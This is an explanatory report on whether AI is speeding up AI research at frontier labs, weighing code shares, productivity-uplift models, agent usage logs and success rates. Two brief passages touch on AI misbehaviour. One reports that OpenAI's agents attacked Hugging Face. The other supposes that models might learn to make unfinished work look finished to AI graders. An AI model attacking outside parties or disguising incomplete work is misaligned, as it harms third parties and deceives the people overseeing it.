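# Is AI Speeding Up AI Research? The Evidence from Inside Frontier Labs

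## What it would mean for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the companies that train the most capable models) now use their own models for part of that work. The models write code, run experiments, prepare training data and help analyse results. Several labs say this already speeds up the development of the next models. However, heavy use of AI inside a lab does not by itself mean that AI is improving faster, which is the main reason the evidence is hard to interpret.

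I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in the mid-1960s that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The idea that AI systems could design and build their own successors, with each generation speeding up the next, is now called recursive self-improvement. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, note that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model's development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without humans. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore use a narrower notion, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing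 power stay fixed. In their model, this happens when a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI methods raises the rate of further gains by more than 1 percent. A lab could automate all of its research and still not meet that condition if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

The question matters because most forecasts of AI extend past trends, which stop being a guide if AI speeds up its own development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of lab researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants worried that faster progress would leave people less time to notice and respond to dangerous capabilities, and that a large acceleration could happen inside companies with few outward signs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead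 treat AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not as a separate species. People who hold this view expect bottlenecks to keep progress gradual. Narayanan predicts that AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and that humans will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he writes that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

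### How a lab develops a model

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An idea might be a change to the model's architecture, a better way to filter training data or a new training procedure. Researchers write code to test it, usually on a small model because full-scale tests are so expensive. METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to see how a training method performs on a frontier model. Ideas that do well in testing go into the main training run, which uses most of a model's training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Staff watch the run for failures and sometimes intervene. Further training then shapes how the model behaves.

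Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes lab research as mostly a grinding pursuit of small efficiency gains, in which research and engineering overlap.

AI entered AI research through the engineering work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened at one lab. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves. They then began pasting in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they handed whole files to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. By 2026 agents could pass hours of work to other agents. Labs also use models for work that needs judgement. Toner and colleagues describe labs using models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, and one lab employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training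 future models, far more than he could have built alone.

There is less evidence about how well AI can choose research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, and in some cases beat human experts. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. Hyperdimensional expects that deciding which projects get computing power, a process that involves persuasion and office politics, will be much harder to automate than coding.

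### From more code to more research

Public discussion of AI-assisted research tends to run together five quantities, which form a chain:

code produced → output per researcher → algorithmic progress → effective compute → capabilities

An estimate of one of them can't be used as an estimate of the next. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, since AI may write more lines for the same function, and people who can get code with almost no effort ask for code they would never have bothered to write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes colleagues who redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such work has some value, but much less per line than the code people used to write by hand.

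Claims about uplift concern output per researcher, meaning how many times more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Kwa distinguishes serial uplift, which is like having every researcher do everything X times faster, from parallel uplift, which is like having X times as many researchers. Serial uplift is worth more, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. When Anthropic published a figure for its staff's productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called its meaning unclear and proposed testing it by asking whether the company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having its technical staff work that many times their current hours without tiring.

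Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the consequence: when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that did not get faster limit the whole. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster. The other work still takes 0.60 of the original time, and the coding falls from 0.40 to 0.08. The total is 0.68, so the researcher works 1/0.68, or about 1.5 times, as fast. If coding took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 1/0.60, or 1.67 times. For a task that takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the rule is:

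speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Once coding is this fast, making it faster still hardly helps. Going from five times to ten times faster raises the researcher's overall speed-up from 1.47 to 1.56. If AI instead made the remaining 60 percent of the work 1.3 times faster, with coding still five times faster, the total would rise to about 1.85. The same applies to whole organisations. Anthropic found that as its staff pushed more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

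Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they can shift towards whatever has become faster, for instance by testing ten variants of an idea where they would once have thought hard and tested one. In the economic models that Kwa uses, Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which code and other work cannot substitute for each other at all. Under a common middle assumption, the example above gives a speed-up of 5 to the power 0.4, or about 1.9, and there is no fixed ceiling. Kwa argues that the extreme case cannot describe Anthropic. Under that case, if coding had filled half of researchers' time, their code output could at most double, but the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) has grown by much more than that. The argument assumes that the new code is worth roughly as much as the old code, which Kwa names as a weak point.

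### From more research to better models

Much of this research aims for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Making researchers faster does not speed up this progress in proportion, because they have to test their ideas, and tests use experiment compute, the compute a lab uses to try things out before a main training run. If researchers plan experiments three times as fast on the same number of chips, the experiments have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute among several possible bottlenecks, along with data and the parts of research that AI cannot yet do.

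Good ideas may also run short. According to Hyperdimensional, a lab with ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, would probably not make ten times the yearly efficiency gains. The existing staff may already be finding most of the practical gains, in which case the extra labour might double the rate of improvement or raise it by only 20 percent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that a faster pace uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up that pace requires a growing uplift.

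Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Suppose a hypothetical lab's training compute and efficiency each triple every year. Its effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. If algorithmic progress runs twice as fast, efficiency triples every six months, or grows ninefold in a year, and effective compute grows 3 × 9 = 27 times. That is three triplings a year instead of two, so effective compute is growing 1.5 times as fast as before. For it to grow twice as fast, algorithmic progress would have to run three times as fast. Cotra estimates that in practice it would have to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

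Capabilities are what the finished model can do. Researchers track them with scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, or METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Acceleration is how many times faster such a score rises than it did in an earlier reference period, whatever the cause. AI-driven acceleration is the part that comes from using AI in research rather than from more compute, staff or data. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a model might improve quickly at the narrow skills AI research needs but less at the broad range of work that matters to the economy.

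Even a small acceleration in AI progress would require a large increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra calculates that for AI alone to double the pace of capability gains, it would have to make researchers roughly 4 to 9 times as productive, on the simple assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

### Early measures and late measures

Code counts, logs of agents' work, staff surveys and trials of developers with and without AI are input measures, which describe what goes into research. They are available early, so a lab that gives its staff a much better coding agent can see more merged code within weeks. But to draw a conclusion about AI progress from that increase, someone has to estimate every step in between.

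Output measures track the results of research, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score, or the capability scores themselves. They bear directly on whether AI is speeding up research, but they come late. Research done with a new coding agent can affect scores only after it has been used in a training run and that run has finished. METR calls acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric". Tests of AI on research problems provide the earliest evidence, because models acquire an ability before labs put it to use. These tests show what AI could contribute, but under conditions simpler than real research.

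Inputs can also grow with no visible effect on outputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that labs now need more automation just to maintain the current pace. A lab in that position would see its code counts and survey results rise while its models improved no faster than before. Slow output measures could cause the opposite error by missing a real speedup for months. Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric is adequate and that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses.

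### Four tests for any signal

When weighing a piece of evidence, it helps to ask whether it measures research progress or only activity, what baseline it uses, whether it can show that AI caused the change, and who reported it.

Activity is much easier to count than progress, which often becomes visible only in retrospect. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have been done, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. This work adds to the code total whether or not it brings the next model closer. Narayanan argues that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are separate steps, and that none implies the next. He also says that across science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress, by most measures, has slowed.

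Any multiple needs a baseline. "Three times as productive" may mean compared with no AI or with last year's tools, and it may refer to the work people did before or to new work they chose because AI is good at it. Acceleration is measured against an earlier period, so a slow reference year makes the following year look fast.

The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Humans could have produced that acceleration without help from AI. Data on individuals have a similar problem, called the selection effect, in which the people or tasks studied differ systematically from those left out. If staff give AI the tasks it does well, comparing tasks done with and without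 AI will overstate how much it helps. Random assignment removes this distortion, but a randomized trial of a whole frontier lab is not practical.

The most informative data belong to the labs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the public evidence comes largely from researchers at those companies, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. But a lab that has found a faster way to do research may not want competitors to learn of it. Outside investigators only partly solve these problems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

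## How much of the labs' code is written by AI

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published numbers on how much of their programming AI does. The numbers have risen quickly, but each company counts something different.

Google's series of figures is the longest. It began in October 2024, when chief executive Sundar Pichai said on an earnings call that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the later figures, which show the share tripling in eighteen months. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Pichai's description of this code in April 2026 as "AI-generated & approved by engineers", so the figure covers code that a person has accepted. It was still Google's latest figure in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google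 Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Because it covers all of Google, including search and advertising, it is weak evidence of how much of the Gemini developers' code AI writes.

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The best figure for the time in between comes from outside the company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50 percent in October 2025, based partly on private conversations with employees. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but that number includes scripts and experimental code. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code, and *Top engineers at Anthropic,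 OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same claim from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's fullest account of its own research, does not give the share of code written by AI. It reports that researchers are contributing code faster, and describes code volume as easy to gather but hard to interpret. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 99.8 percent of OpenAI employees' output tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, came from the coding agent Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. This figure is easy to mistake for a code share, but it compares only two AI products and would be the same if staff still wrote most of their code by hand. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes a product of about a million lines, built in five months with no human-written code. A new project designed around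 agents can evidently reach 100 percent AI-written code, but that does not give the share in OpenAI's research code.

| Date | Company | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | more than 25% | new code generated by AI |
| before February 2025 | Anthropic | low single digits | merged lines attributed to Claude |
| 2025 | Google | about 30% | new code generated by AI |
| autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | new code generated by AI |
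| October 2025 | Anthropic | about 50% | merged lines, as estimated by Redwood Research |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | new code generated by AI and approved by engineers |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | merged lines attributed to Claude |
| 2026 | Anthropic | 90% or more | leaders' estimate, including scripts and experiments |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | 99.8% | employees' AI output that came from Codex; not a code share |

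### What moves the share

A code share is a simple fraction:

code share = code attributed to AI / all code counted

AI's share of the code depends heavily on whether it is measured in lines or changes. If an agent makes one change of 2,000 lines and engineers make nineteen changes of 20 lines each, AI has written 84 percent of the lines but made only 5 percent of the changes. The share also depends on which code is counted. People often write scripts that they run once and throw away, and they hand this kind of work to AI most readily. Redwood Research estimated that including all such useful code would have raised Anthropic's share in October 2025 from around 50 percent to closer to 90.

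The meaning of "AI-generated" can also change over a series of figures. An autocomplete tool finishes a line a programmer has begun, while an agent may write a whole file from a one-sentence request. Both can count as AI-generated code, although the programmer does far more of the thinking in the first case. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google was now shifting to agents, so its 25 percent and 75 percent figures probably reflect different kinds of help.

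Some errors make the share too low. Anthropic says its system for attributing code has gaps, and the lines not credited to Claude include files generated by other software. If Claude wrote 820 of 1,000 merged lines, a conventional program generated 100, and people typed 80, the reported share would be 82 percent. Excluding the generated lines would raise it to 820 of 900, or 91 percent. Counting generated files could explain part of the gap between Anthropic's official figure and its leaders' figure.

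Even with these corrections, the share of code written by AI doesn't measure output. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a month by hand. With AI it produces the same 1,000 lines, of which AI writes 400, and AI also writes 5,000 lines of dashboards, extra tests and small tools. AI has now written 5,400 of 6,000 lines, or 90 percent. With that same share, the team's useful output has risen 10 percent if each extra line is worth 2 percent of an old one, and sixfold if each is worth as much as an old one.

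For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90 percent of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive. It added that staff at an AI company may use AI more than is efficient, to learn how to use it or to test their own product. A reader objected that reviewers keep bad code out of a shared codebase, so a gain below fourfold would be surprising. But reviewers mostly check whether code is correct and well made, so a working dashboard that nobody needed can still pass.

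### The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not specify whose code he meant, or whether code had to be merged to count.

If the forecast was about the whole software industry, it failed. When The Information asked Claude to grade it after six months, Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better sources also give figures well below 90 percent. EconoTimes reports that the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or "significantly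 assisted" an average of 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub at about 4 percent, though Claude Code is only one of many AI coding tools.

The dispute has mostly been about Anthropic. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Some weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but limited this to many teams when Benioff asked whether it meant all the code. Redwood Research concluded that AI wrote at least 90 percent of merged lines on only a minority of teams. The forecast was wrong by a wide margin at its deadline if only merged lines count, but it may have been right if the count also includes code such as single-use scripts. AI's share of Anthropic's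 code in the same month could therefore be 50 percent or close to 90.

Redwood Research expected the stricter version to come true 9 to 15 months after the forecast. At 14 months, Anthropic reported its figure of more than 80 percent. If generated files made up enough of the remainder, Claude was by then writing about 90 percent of the lines outside those files. Redwood Research had also urged Anthropic to publish the number with a precise definition, and the company partially defined its 2026 figure.

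According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei said that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs just as many engineers, and perhaps more, because each can get more done.

### Eight times as much code

Code volume at least shows whether total output has grown. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) gives intermediate figures of 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Kwa also points out that the 8 is an average over all contributors, not a median. A small group of very heavy users could account for much of the increase.

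If engineers merge 8 times as much code as before and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent is 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code can't be writing more of it than before, so either Claude's true share is well above 80 percent, or a large part of the remainder consists of generated files and Claude's unattributed work.

Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity over quality. It says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding code. But the company had reasons to present strong numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* notes that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

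Code volume has also risen sharply outside the labs. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly fourteen times the earlier rate. The amount of work that reaches users has grown much less. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, the economist Brad DeLong quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* showing that coders created or edited almost 300 percent more files, but submitted only 150 percent more work for review and made 30 percent more full releases, and downloads did not increase. Downloads are a poor measure of a lab's research code, which has no customers. The gap between files edited and work submitted is more relevant because it arises before customers are involved.

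### Quality and review

Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. On the first point, its staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year, so rework per task appears to be falling. On the second, the company relies on opinion. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agree.

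Outside evidence is less favourable. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source projects, and it counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. The agents worked without human feedback, and an Anthropic engineer who directs the agent and reads its work should do better, but the finding does show that code can pass tests without being good enough to merge. Google employees have been sharing memes about how bad the company's AI is at coding and how it makes their jobs harder, according to 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*. The memes can't show how common the complaint is, but they do show that a 75 percent share can coexist with frustration among the people who approve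 the code.

Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. However, this was product maintenance rather than development of the next model.

Reviewing all this code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which expects its engineers to stop writing code and spend their time reviewing it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

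The review bottleneck also affects the statistic. Merged code is a better measure than raw code only because someone has decided that it belongs in the codebase. If engineers read each change less carefully to keep up, merged volume will rise but become a less reliable measure. Kwa also raises the possibility that researchers with very high uplift would no longer have time to read their code, which could make it even more bloated.

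### Inferring uplift from code volume

Kwa's note is the most careful attempt to estimate uplift from the 8x figure. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central guess.

The simplest version uses the middle assumption about substitution introduced earlier, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. If code output has grown by a factor M, and coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, then:

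uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on this choice. Uplift would be 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time, and 1.7 if it took a quarter.

Kwa then drops the middle assumption and lets σ stand for how easily code can substitute for other research work. At σ = 0 it cannot substitute at all, σ = 1 is Cobb-Douglas, and higher values mean easier substitution. Writing g for the speed-up per hour of coding and U for uplift, the model is:

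U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The second equation assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. For σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the first equation reduces to U = (g + 1)/2 and the second to 8 = g²/U. Solving them gives g of about 4.8 and U of about 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are surprisingly similar:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
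|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so they would need an enormous speed-up to produce eight times the code, and that speed-up would free a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel at M = 8. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M = e², or about 7.39, hence the note's title.

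Kwa also uses the table to rule out very low values of σ. One such value would mean that Anthropic's researchers code 114 times faster and spend 3.5 percent of their time coding, which few people would believe.

Kwa also considers a version in which AI helps less with important code. It splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes work is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes work. If AI made writing small tools 8 times faster, for example, it would make writing critical code twice as fast. Uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

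All of these results depend on counting a line of new code as equivalent to a comparable line of old code. With β at 0.5, uplift reaches 2 only if useful code has grown at least fourfold, so discounting the 8x by a little more than half is enough to overturn the conclusion. AI's wordiness might account for most of that discount. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Using the central value, 1.83, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of about two, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models are not much wordier. This is a good reply on wordiness, but the later growth, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, could still consist largely of code with little value.

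Kwa argues that researchers would not spend time on barely useful code if it were worthless. His colleagues get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code, so by his reasoning, for each hour it would take by hand, it must be worth at least 4 percent as much as the core code they could have written instead. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he infers the code's value from the time people choose to spend on it, and he concedes that people may also write code with AI because it is fun, convenient or company policy. The 8x figure also covers everyone who contributes code, and Kwa notes that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research.

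Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that twofold uplift is plausible but thinks the note relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Putting 2.5 into Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. The result is also more sensitive to σ, because 2.5 is far from e². The same equations give 1.72 at σ = 0.5 and 1.45 at σ = 2. Rush's discounts are guesses, but no less reasonable than Kwa's starting assumptions. The 8x figure is therefore good evidence that agents have made Anthropic's researchers considerably more productive, but weak evidence that the gain is above twofold.

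Kwa's estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, and Anthropic's staff reported a still higher median of 4x in a survey. But research as a whole speeds up less than researchers' work does, because it also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the speed of research grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. By that rule, 2.83 times the labour with unchanged compute makes research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa thinks this may be why Anthropic could state in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress while its engineers were merging several times as much code. He adds that internal data, starting with how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time between coding and everything else, could settle part of the argument.

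## How much work AI agents do inside the labs

Labs also log how long their coding agents run, what staff ask of them and how often a person has to step in. These logs cover experiments, debugging and analysis as well as code, so they reflect research work better than counts of lines of code do. OpenAI published a detailed set on September 6, 2026, and announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

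### What an agent-workday is

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June the ratio had been below 1. OpenAI adds up the time that all its researchers' agents spend running and converts it into eight-hour days:

agent-workdays per human workday = (total agent runtime in hours / 8) / human workdays

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the 3.1 figure equals 24.8 hours of agent runtime per human workday, including subagents (agents started by other agents). That is roughly one agent running day and night for each staff member. A researcher could also reach about the same total in an afternoon by starting one agent that launches four more and letting all five run for five hours.

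An agent-workday therefore measures time spent, which is a poor guide to output. The five agents might spend their five hours on the same failed fix, and the ratio would rise as much as if they had finished something useful. They might also get far more done than a person would in that time. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging flag that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. If a single agent did that work, it used a quarter of an agent-workday.

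Use also varies widely around the average. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the API prices an outside customer would pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A fairly small group of heavy users probably accounts for most of the agent time. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

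Usage has kept growing since. OpenAI published a second report in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its October figures for daily spending as $2,400 at the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, up 62 and 105 percent in one month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases the growth rate in its title on a trend fitted to the spending data. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

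Token counts have also risen steeply. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. A 50-fold increase in tokens doesn't mean that researchers got 50 times as much research done.

### More experiments, and more chips to run them on

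The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than runtime is. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. Use of Codex grew over the same period.

However, OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period. A lab that doubles its chips per researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size, even if agents save no time. The two causes can also work together, since extra chips are of little use if researchers can't prepare experiments fast enough to keep them busy. To separate the two effects, we would need to know, for instance, whether chips sat idle before the lab used agents because researchers had nothing ready to run.

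The August record may also partly reflect a shift of compute between models. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in response. On August 7, OpenAI also restricted work on its new Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. If experiments on those other models used less compute, the same compute would have allowed more experiments, and the count would have risen without anyone working faster.

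### What researchers delegate

OpenAI classified its agents' tokens by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the work was writing research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

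High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Token counts understate planning, because a decision about which project gets next month's chips can fit in one sentence, while the code to implement it may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The division of labour looks similar outside the labs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew the field well, so some of what agents achieve at a lab depends on the skill of the researchers directing them.

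Researchers are asking their colleagues for less technical help as AI agents provide more of it. At OpenAI, posts have declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said people now ask Claude for small favours they used to ask of each other, such as getting a script to run.

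The drop in questions to colleagues is some of the most useful evidence in the logs because it concerns work that people were already doing, whereas total runtime and code volume also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. When an agent answers a question, the researcher gets the answer sooner and a colleague saves time. Better infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, so agents may not explain the whole drop.

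### How often people have to step in

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in OpenAI's September report, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had steered the agent, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction, but having to keep checking on agents limits how many one researcher can usefully run.

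The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no intervention. Anthropic's closest equivalent comes from its Claude Code sessions, which a separate Claude reads and scores. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic sorts the tasks into four types, from trivial to open-ended.

| Company | Tasks | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
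|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | two to four hours for a person | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | four to eight hours for a person | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | most open-ended problems | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |

Anthropic's 76 percent is more than twice OpenAI's 35 percent, although OpenAI's figure is five months newer. It would be surprising if Anthropic's agents were that much more reliable. The percentages depend too much on how the tasks and human involvement are defined to compare across companies. For example, an open-ended problem may take less than four hours, and a researcher who gives an agent extra information has arguably intervened without correcting anything. The rise within each company's series is more informative.

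Success also varies widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The remaining 75 percent includes tasks that agents completed with some human help, so Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, misreads it as a failure rate.

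The success rate can rise without the agents improving, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents complete 60 percent of routine tasks and 20 percent of difficult ones, and both kinds take a person about five hours. If routine tasks go from a quarter of delegated tasks to three quarters, the success rate rises from 30 to 50 percent with no change in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its comparison. Its September figures also exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome, and the remaining tasks may be easier than average.

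The mix of tasks could equally have shifted toward harder work as researchers came to trust the agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Those users are outside OpenAI, but OpenAI says its own researchers are delegating more complex tasks too. A change in the mix would also have to be extreme to produce Anthropic's 50-point rise by itself, so most of that rise is probably real improvement.

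The AI judges are harder to assess. A judge that reads a session can't detect a fault that surfaces a week later, and when Claude judges another Claude's work, it may miss the same mistakes. If the judge is equally lenient every month, its ratings will be too high but the trend will be about right. If newer models get better at making unfinished work look finished, the trend will be wrong too.

### Choosing the next step

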